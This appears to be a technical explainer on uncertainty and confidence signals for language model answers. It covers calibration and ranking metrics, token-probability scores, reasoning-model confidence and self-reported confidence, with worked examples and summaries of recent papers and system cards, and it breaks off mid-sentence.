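# Uncertainty signals for language model answers, and why their guarantees fail in deployment

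## What an uncertainty signal is and how its quality is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some of its answers to questions are wrong. An *uncertainty signal* is a number that a system computes for a single answer to indicate how likely that answer is to be wrong. A *confidence score* reverses the scale, so a high value means the answer is probably right. The number can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer, from a confidence level stated in the model's output, or from agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

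Researchers have proposed many uncertainty signals, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 of them. The field has no agreed definition of the uncertainty these signals are meant to capture, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They instead define it practically, as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a real number, which should be lower when the answer is correct. By that definition, the only test of a signal is how well it tracks correctness, so most of this section is about how researchers measure that.

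### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw that follows the probabilities, and the model repeats the step with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

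$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

After the words "The capital of Australia is", a weak model might assign a probability of 0.55 to "Canberra" and 0.40 to "Sydney". If the next word is drawn at random from these probabilities, it will be "Sydney" two times in five. The wrong sentence has the same grammar and tone as the right one because the same procedure wrote both, and it doesn't show the reader the 0.40 probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites tests in law where leading models presented invented court decisions with complete assurance, and tests in medicine where they gave wrong drug dosages that a lay reader cannot easily spot.

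A system can use the score to treat the two sentences differently. It can show the answer, abstain, or pass the question to a person. Agnimo and colleagues also mention sending doubtful answers for extra verification, or searching for documents when uncertainty is high. When a program acts on a model's output without a human reading it first, it can use the score to determine whether to act, ask the user or stop.

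### From a score to a decision

Each of these uses needs a *threshold*, the score above which the system answers and below which it abstains. To find one, an operator has to collect questions, let the model answer them, mark each answer right or wrong, and look for the threshold that gives the desired result, such as catching 80% of the wrong answers. The marked answers form the *calibration set*. Despite the name, using this set to choose a threshold does not by itself ensure that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Methods such as conformal risk control choose the threshold in a way that also gives a bound on the error rate.

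The mark on each answer is its *correctness label*. For some tasks a program can assign the label by checking the final number in a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. Free text is harder to mark because two correct answers, such as "the Bard of Avon" and "William Shakespeare", may share no words. Researchers therefore often use another language model as a *judge*, giving it the question, the answer and a reference answer. Bakman and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Agnimo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on three of their four tasks, and labels from human annotators on the fourth.

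A judge makes mistakes, and these affect every figure computed from its labels. The figures also depend on what counts as an error. On the task with human labels, where models work from supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues counted an answer as bad if any passage in it lacked support in those documents, even if the passage was true. For long answers, they used a graded label based on the number and share of claims that were supported, and converted it to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 for metrics that require one. A signal's reported quality is therefore specific to the model, questions and marking scheme used.

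### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a score is perfectly calibrated, a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 70% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold, because right and wrong answers get the same score. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Every pair is a tie in this example, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

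If the same model instead gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, its AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values removes every error. But its calibration is very poor, because its average stated confidence is 98.7% and its accuracy is still 70%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. That is fair where a person reads "98%" beside an answer and acts on it. It is harder to accept for a system that abstains below a threshold, because the operator sets the threshold using labelled data and the scale of the score doesn't matter. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. Given enough labelled answers, an operator can convert each score into the accuracy that goes with it, which fixes calibration for questions of that kind. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC the same.

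### The metrics, worked on five answers

The invented example below has five answers, three of them right.

| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.85 | no | 0.7225 |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 0.1600 |
| E | 0.40 | no | 0.1600 |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

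$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.75, answers A to C have mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.67, while D and E have 0.50 for both. ECE is $\tfrac{3}{5} \times 0.233 = 0.14$. If each answer has its own bin, ECE rises to 0.36, even though the model is the same. This dependence on the bins is a known weakness. Another is that the constant 70% model has an ECE of zero, although its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer, and is right on 80% of law questions and 100% of geography questions, has an ECE of zero if the two subjects are equally common. If the share of law questions rises, accuracy falls below 90% and the model is no longer calibrated.

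**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 1.055, so the Brier score is 0.211, and lower is better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that only the true probabilities minimise it in expectation, so unlike ECE it doesn't give a constant score a perfect mark. But it combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy in one number, which doesn't show how much each contributes. A constant score equal to the accuracy $a$ gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time, although in both cases the constant score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

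**AUROC** in symbols, with $s(x^+)$ the confidence of a right answer and $s(x^-)$ that of a wrong one, is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr)$$

The table has three right and two wrong answers, which make six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, and in the sixth, C is wrong but scores higher than D, which is right. AUROC is therefore $5/6$, or 0.83. If a careless judge had marked C as right, E would be the only wrong answer and AUROC would be 1. Judging errors also distort AUROC on larger test sets, in proportion to their share of the labels, and a judge is most likely to be fooled by the plausible wrong answers that are most important to catch. Because AUROC uses only the order of the scores, it also applies to signals that are not probabilities, for which ECE and the Brier score have no meaning.

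**The prediction rejection ratio** (PRR) asks how much abstention helps. Remove the least confident answers one after another and record the accuracy of the rest. In the table it runs 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as five, four, three, two and one answers remain, and the average, a rough stand-in for the area under the curve, is 0.803. Removing answers at random would leave accuracy at 0.60 throughout. An oracle that always removed the wrong answers first would average 0.87. Then

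$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{U} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.803 - 0.60}{0.87 - 0.60} \approx 0.75$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_U$ is the area for the uncertainty signal. The signal achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. Zero means no better than random, and a signal that ranks answers backwards goes negative. The average runs over every rejection rate, though, including rates at which the system would answer almost nothing, so two signals with equal PRR can differ a good deal at the rate an operator wants.

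The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes how the share of flagged answers that are wrong changes as the system flags more answers. A constant score gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all answers that are wrong, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. Rank-calibration error measures whether expected answer quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises, and it also works with graded labels.

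AUROC and PRR both summarise all thresholds at once, and a deployed system has one. Suppose that on a new kind of question every confidence score comes out 0.2 lower, with the order unchanged. AUROC on the new questions is as good as before, yet the old threshold now rejects many more answers. Bakman and colleagues built a metric for this problem, *average recall error*. Recall here is the share of wrong answers that the signal flags. For each of $K$ target recalls $g_k$ they choose a threshold on the calibration set, apply it to separate test questions, and compare the recall $h_k$ they get with the one they aimed for:

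$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{|h_1 - g_1| + |h_2 - g_2| + \cdots + |h_K - g_K|}{K}$$

The targets run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. If a threshold is meant to catch 80% of errors but catches only 65%, it contributes a gap of 0.15 to the average. This metric comes closest of those here to measuring what an operator needs to know, though it penalizes catching too many errors as much as catching too few.

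### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A low score can have two different causes. One is what statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty. For example, the right answer to "When did the war end?" depends on the war, and more training would not tell the model which one the user meant. The other is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data or checking a reference work would reduce. For example, "In what year was this minor painter born?" has one right answer, but it may not have been in the model's training data.

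The standard metrics count wrong answers the same way whether the question was ambiguous or the model lacked knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention when the question is ambiguous, and retrieval or further training when knowledge is missing. For a chatbot, asking a clarifying question, such as which war the user meant, would often be better than abstaining. The system needs to know which case it faces, and a single number doesn't distinguish them. Some signals can be mathematically decomposed into the two kinds of uncertainty, but Bakman and colleagues observe that many of the signals in use are heuristics that don't fit such a framework.

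### What model developers report

ECE and the Brier score need only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks with short or checkable answers already provide enough to compute both. But developers mostly don't publish these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks but didn't report calibration. They read the most recent model cards in May 2026 and offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which documented how training on human ratings affected calibration.

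Three newer system cards show little change, with no calibration metric in the sections where one would expect it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, marks answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or abstained. It reports a net score of 0.49, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. The card's honesty section includes a test named "Overconfidence", which measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, uses the same three marks and reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, gives error rates on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

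Anthropic's net score rewards abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so answering raises the expected score only when $p$ exceeds one half. But a model that gets 60% right and 10% wrong and abstains on 30% scores 0.5, the same as a model that answers everything and gets 75% right. The breakdown into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is therefore more informative than the total. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!* (June 2026) that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the tested models for factual recall on this benchmark and 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

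Even the full breakdown describes only one cut-off, the one the model arrived at in training. An operator who wants a stricter cut-off would need to know how errors fall as the cut-off rises, which the three marks don't measure. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A calibration table would have shown how often that happens at each level of stated confidence.

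## Token probabilities

The uncertainty signals that need the least computation use the token probabilities that the model already computes while writing its answer. They require access to those probabilities, but the model doesn't have to answer a follow-up question or generate several answers.

### From one token to a whole answer

The model computes each token's probability from a number called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ of the whole vocabulary into probabilities that add up to 1:

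$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

When the model generates a token, the software can record the natural logarithm of that token's probability, called its *log-probability*. This is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Multiplying the token probabilities of a long answer can give a number too small for a computer to store, so programs add the log-probabilities instead, which gives the logarithm of the same product.

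Suppose a model answers "When was Albert Einstein born?" with "14 March 1879". To keep the arithmetic short, assume each word is one token with a single alternative. For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "March" and 0.2 to "April".

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.325 | 0.80 |
| March | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
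| 1879 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.199 | 0.90 |

The *sequence probability* is the product of the token probabilities, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. The log-probabilities add up to −0.380, and $e^{-0.380}$ is again about 0.68. The *negative log-likelihood* is this sum with its sign reversed, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely.

The *length-normalised score* divides the sum by the number of tokens $T$ before converting it back, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities:

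$$(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T} = e^{(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T)/T}$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities here is 0.88, and its inverse, 1.13, is the answer's *perplexity*. *CoT-UQ* (2025) proposes a score for answers with written reasoning and compares it with two simpler summaries, the ordinary mean of the probabilities (also 0.88 here) and the lowest probability (0.80).

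Entropy and margin also take account of the tokens the model did not write. The entropy at step $t$ measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

The *mean token entropy* is the average of the token entropies over the answer, 0.34 in the example. The *token margin* is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, and it averages 0.77 in the example. *ChainUQ* (2026) includes the log-probabilities of these two tokens among the inputs to its calibration step.

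Entropy and margin can disagree. If the remaining 0.2 at "March" were spread evenly over ten other months, entropy would rise from 0.50 to 0.96, indicating more doubt, but the margin would widen from 0.60 to 0.78, indicating less.

### The chance of a wording and the chance of being right

Suppose the model instead writes "He was born on 14 March 1879", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 for the four added words and the same three probabilities as before for the date. The product drops from 0.68 to 0.20, even though the date is the same and just as likely to be right.

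Length normalisation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the geometric mean still falls from 0.88 to 0.80. It also introduces an error in the other direction. Ten added tokens at 0.99 each, such as a stock phrase that repeats the question, would raise the geometric mean to 0.96 and make the doubt about the month much harder to see in the score.

In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) compared the plain sum with the length-normalised version on five older open models with 2 to 40 billion parameters. On trivia and school science questions, the plain sum ranked answers better in eight of ten comparisons, with AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81. But they marked an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer, and a long sentence that contains a short reference answer scores badly on that measure. The labels therefore favour short answers,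 as the plain sum does, which may explain some of the plain sum's advantage.

Even a perfect correction for length would leave a larger problem. The sequence probability is the chance that the model writes exactly these words. If it is equally likely to begin with "14" or with "March", as in "March 14, 1879", neither version can have a probability above 0.5, though both give the right date. The chance that the model states the claim at all is the sum over every wording of it:

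$$P(\text{claim} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{states the claim}} P(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list all the wordings, so in practice researchers estimate this sum by drawing several answers.

The probability that a model states a claim can differ from the probability that the claim is true. If a wrong date appears on many websites, a model trained on them may give it a probability of 0.95. The two probabilities can be close in base models, because training to predict text rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, but later training often widens the gap.

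Multiple-choice questions remove the wording problem, because the answer is a single letter. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested the probability of the chosen letter in four models that answered without reasoning first. This probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 across two benchmarks, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the models' ratings of their own confidence on a ten-step scale. The letter's probability therefore carries information about correctness, but it still ranks many wrong answers above right ones, even without variation in wording.

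### Giving weight to the words that matter

In the longer sentence about Einstein, most of the drop in probability came from words unrelated to the date. Two methods are designed to leave such words out of the score.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, weight each token by how much the meaning changes without it. Their method, TokenSAR, deletes one token at a time and has a separate model rate the similarity of the full and shortened texts from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. Dividing by the total gives weights $\tilde R_t$ that add up to 1, and the score is

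$$\mathrm{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{t} \tilde R_t \log p_t$$

Suppose each word in "He was born on" gets a weight of 0.05, and the three parts of the date get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The weighted sum of the negative log probabilities is 0.164, equivalent to an average probability of 0.85. The unweighted average is 0.80, so weighting brings the result closer to the 0.88 for the date alone.

TokenSAR recovers the accuracy lost to length normalisation but barely improves on the plain sum, at least on short answers. Over four chat models and two question sets, with five answers sampled per question, its average AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. Duan and colleagues got a larger gain, to 0.727, from a companion method that compares the sampled answers with each other.

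*Claim-conditioned probability* instead takes into account the alternatives to each word. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) points out that a word can have a low probability because the model could use several synonyms or mention several different facts next. Low probability suggests an error only when the alternatives are conflicting facts.

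Their method takes the ten likeliest alternatives at each position and substitutes each one into the text. A small language-inference model then classifies the new version as implying the original, contradicting it or neither. The score divides the probability of the words that keep the meaning by the probability of all words that either keep it or contradict it:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{implies}} P(x_j^k)}{\sum_{k:\,\text{implies or contradicts}} P(x_j^k)}$$

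Suppose a model writes "She worked as a doctor" in a biography, having given "doctor" a probability of 0.40, "physician" 0.20, "lawyer" 0.15 and "volunteer" 0.25. "Physician" keeps the meaning and "lawyer" contradicts it. "Volunteer" does neither, since a doctor can also volunteer, so it is left out of the calculation. The score for "doctor" is the total probability of the words that keep the meaning, divided by the total for those that keep or contradict it. This gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, twice the raw probability of "doctor". Function words such as "of" automatically get a score of 1, and a claim's score is the product of the scores of its words.

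Fadeeva and colleagues tried this on biographies of famous people, which they split into single claims and labelled with an automatic fact-checker. For four models writing in English, AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71, 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the best simpler token-probability score. On 100 claims labelled by people, AUROC was 0.78, against 0.69 for token entropy. That sample is small, but the method also improved on the simpler scores in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The extra model added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller version that worked about as well.

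This is a clearer gain than TokenSAR's. One would expect that for long texts with many claims, because they offer more choices of wording and order. But the AUROC is 0.66 for two of the four models, which means that a true claim outranks a false one only about two times in three.

### Hidden probabilities, temperature and random tasks

All of these scores require probabilities that some providers withhold. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that models in the GPT-5 series return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A reply in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A developer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting output in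 a fixed data format. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Google's API rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model.

Providers that return token probabilities usually return only the top few. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, received 20 per position from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and note that this makes computed entropies slightly too low. Claim-conditioned probability also works less well with fewer tokens, because it relies on the alternatives at each position. Its AUROC fell by 0.02 when Fadeeva and colleagues reduced the number of alternatives from ten to five, then the most that OpenAI's API returned.

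An operator without access to a model's token probabilities can run a second, open model over the finished answer and use its probabilities instead. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes two such scores, one based on how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model and the other on that model's mean entropy at those positions. Either score can help when the first model gave a high probability to something false, provided the second model doesn't share the error.

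Token probabilities also depend on *temperature*, a setting $\tau$ that divides every logit before the softmax. "March" and "April" have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at $\tau = 1$, 0.94 and 0.06 at $\tau = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $\tau = 2$, although the model's knowledge of Einstein is the same in each case. A threshold set at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another, and an operator has to know whether the software records the probabilities before or after dividing the logits by $\tau$.

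An operator with labelled answers can also use temperature to correct confidence, by finding the value that best matches confidence to accuracy and using it only for scoring. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) did this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* for the final answers of five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.7 to 4.5, all above 1, which means the raw probabilities were too high in every case.

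Some requests call for a random answer, and for these a high token probability is an error. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" every time with a probability of almost 1.0, where 0.5 would be correct. For a die roll, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the request specified a fair die. Every token-probability score would rate these answers as very reliable. A model that picked a playing card at random would give each card a probability of 1/52, and a system that abstains below a probability threshold would reject its choice.

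### Answers that follow long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, and that text usually determines the answer. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C has a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned test of token probabilities against correctness that ran into this problem.

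Ma and colleagues measured the effect on three problem sets. On the hardest, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking was right 81% of the time, and its answer tokens had an expected calibration error of 0.190. These two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model had given practically every answer a probability of 1, whether or not it was right.

Averaging the token probabilities over the whole text, including the reasoning, gave a lower calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Ma and colleagues also found that the running average drifts upwards in texts that end in a right answer and downwards in those that end in a wrong one, though the differences at any single token are tiny and add up slowly. The error was still high for Llama-3.2-3B on the hardest set, where 26% of its answers were right, falling only from 0.73 to 0.64. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts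 LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also reports scores above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and a rank correlation with correctness of only 0.17.

Confidence scores for long reasoning may largely reflect its length. The DeepConf method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the score. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small reasoning model solve each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times and tested whether the score could tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. On the harder benchmark, the score's AUROC was 0.585, while preferring the shorter attempt reached 0.715. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length explained, its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.486 on one benchmark and 0.520 on the other.

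The minimum falls with length mostly for a statistical reason. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer text gives it more chances to drift low. Shuffling a text's tokens, which keeps the same values but destroys the drift, removed most of the fall. The study covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on the harder benchmark only 31 problems had both right and wrong attempts. It also compares attempts at a single problem, while a system that abstains has to compare answers to different problems. Still, anyone who proposes a score for long reasoning should show that it works better than a word count.

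Li, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) raised a similar doubt in *Probability Is Not Enough* and based a method on it. They started from an existing score that multiplies the probabilities of only the reasoning tokens that matter most for the answer. Replacing all of these probabilities with one constant generally improved calibration. The score then depended only on how many tokens had been selected, so the probabilities themselves had apparently contributed little to its calibration.

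They therefore looked for a more informative thing to count. A second, smaller model reads the same reasoning, and at each position the method compares the two models' distributions $P_t$ and $Q_t$ over the next token by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_t, Q_t) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P_t + Q_t}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q_t)$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. A token is called a *divergent token* if the divergence at its position exceeds a set limit. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each divergent token, to a minimum of 0.05 at ten. An answer with three divergent tokens therefore gets a confidence of 0.68. A variant instead raises the mean token probability to the power *n* + 4, where *n* is the number of divergent tokens.

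Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the average results were as follows.

| Score | Calibration error (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 39.3 | 73.8 |
| Mean token probability | 42.4 | 72.7 |
| Mean token entropy, as a confidence | 32.7 | 73.2 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 13.0 | 75.3 |
| Count combined with mean probability | 13.2 | 80.8 |

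The calibration figures depend on the mix of answers in the test sets, which Li and colleagues balanced so that half were right and half wrong. On such a set, a score that is always near 0.95 has an error of about 45 points, whatever the model's real accuracy. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, got 76% of the MATH-500 problems right, so the gap on the original mix would be nearer 19 points. It got 13% of the AIME 2024 competition problems right, so the gap there would exceed 80 points. A scale that runs evenly from 0.95 down to 0.05 happens to suit a half-and-half test set, and an operator would have to refit it for any other mix.

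AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix. By that measure, the count alone is slightly better than the ordinary scores, and the combined version is better by seven points. Text length doesn't fully explain this. When Li and colleagues divided the count by the length of the reasoning, accuracy still fell from about 98% in the lowest tenth of texts to about 50% in the highest. All the tests are on mathematics, so how well the count works on factual questions is unknown.

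The count also works when the provider hides its probabilities, because two outside models can read the published reasoning. Li and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-V3.2 with two small Qwen models. The count's calibration error averaged 14 to 16 points, against 32 to 40 for the confidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 stated in its answers. But the stated confidence often ranked the answers better. On AIME 2024, for example, its AUROC was 85.5%, against 67.1% for the count. Raising the stated confidence to the power of the count plus four ranked the answers nearly as well as the stated confidence alone and cut its calibration error by 12 to 36 points.

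## Asking the model how sure it is

A token probability measures the chance of one particular wording, and some providers hide it. A developer can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The prompt can request a confidence level as part of the answer, or a second prompt can show the model the finished answer and ask whether it is true, and the developer then reads the probability of the word "True".

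### The two procedures

*Verbalised confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes with its answer. A request for it might read:

> When was Albert Einstein born? Give your answer, then a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that it is right.

When asked for an answer and a confidence percentage, the model might write "14 March 1879" followed by "95", which the system reads as a confidence of 0.95. The request can instead offer a list of phrases, such as "almost certain" and "unlikely", which the system converts to numbers. Both methods work with any model that returns text. But the model produces "95" token by token, just as it produces the date, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often such answers are right unless developers trained the model for that.

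Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the other procedure, *P(True)*. The model first answers the question as usual. The system then sends a second request:

> Question: When was Albert Einstein born? Suggested answer: 14 March 1879. Is this answer True or False? Reply with one word.

The system ignores the reply and reads the probabilities of the two possible words:

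$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "True", 0.10 to "true", 0.20 to "False" and 0.10 to everything else. The two spellings of "True" add up to 0.70, so P(True) is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.78. The score comes from a single word however long the answer is, so extra words no longer lower it automatically. This method requires a second request, and it still needs token probabilities. Without them, the system can send the request ten times and count how often the reply is "True".

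### The first experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested P(True) on four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and short Python programs. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 marked examples, the largest model's values matched its accuracy fairly well. The examples improved calibration more than ranking. These examples came from the same test as the question, so an operator who wants this result needs marked answers to similar questions.

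Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, probably because a model's own mistakes are usually answers it rates as plausible. Showing a model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with mathematics and code.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, turned to chat models, most of which then hid their token probabilities. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

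| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by repeated requests | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number, in the same reply as the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with a number for each | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
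| Phrase, converted with values from a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted with values fitted to marked answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for four guesses helped most among the methods that need no marked answers. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The ranking of answers changed much less than their calibration. On trivia, accuracy averaged over all answer rates was 0.869 with sampled answers and 0.879 with a single stated number. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, it was lower with the stated number (0.839) than with sampled answers (0.915).

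*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported worse results on eight tests that focused more on reasoning. GPT-4 did best of the five models, with an average calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63. GPT-3 had an error of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. Most of the stated confidence values were multiples of five between 80 and 100.

One of their results shows how a constant score can have a low calibration error. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it gave 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% right. The calibration error was only 0.064, but no threshold on that confidence could have separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

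### Recent models

Some newer models use the scale much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, had the lowest (best) Brier scores, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, at 0.367.

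The paper compares these scores with 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five models did worse, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because a model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clearly poor, since it would have scored better by always stating 50%.

A better baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so this baseline would score 0.143, and the model's stated confidence scored about 28% lower. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, about half the corresponding baseline of 0.208. By this measure, the volunteer was considerably better than Gemini at recognizing which of their own answers were wrong, though one person is a small sample.

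Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, gives a less flattering picture of the same models. Its leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer science proofs that uses the same measure, writes it as

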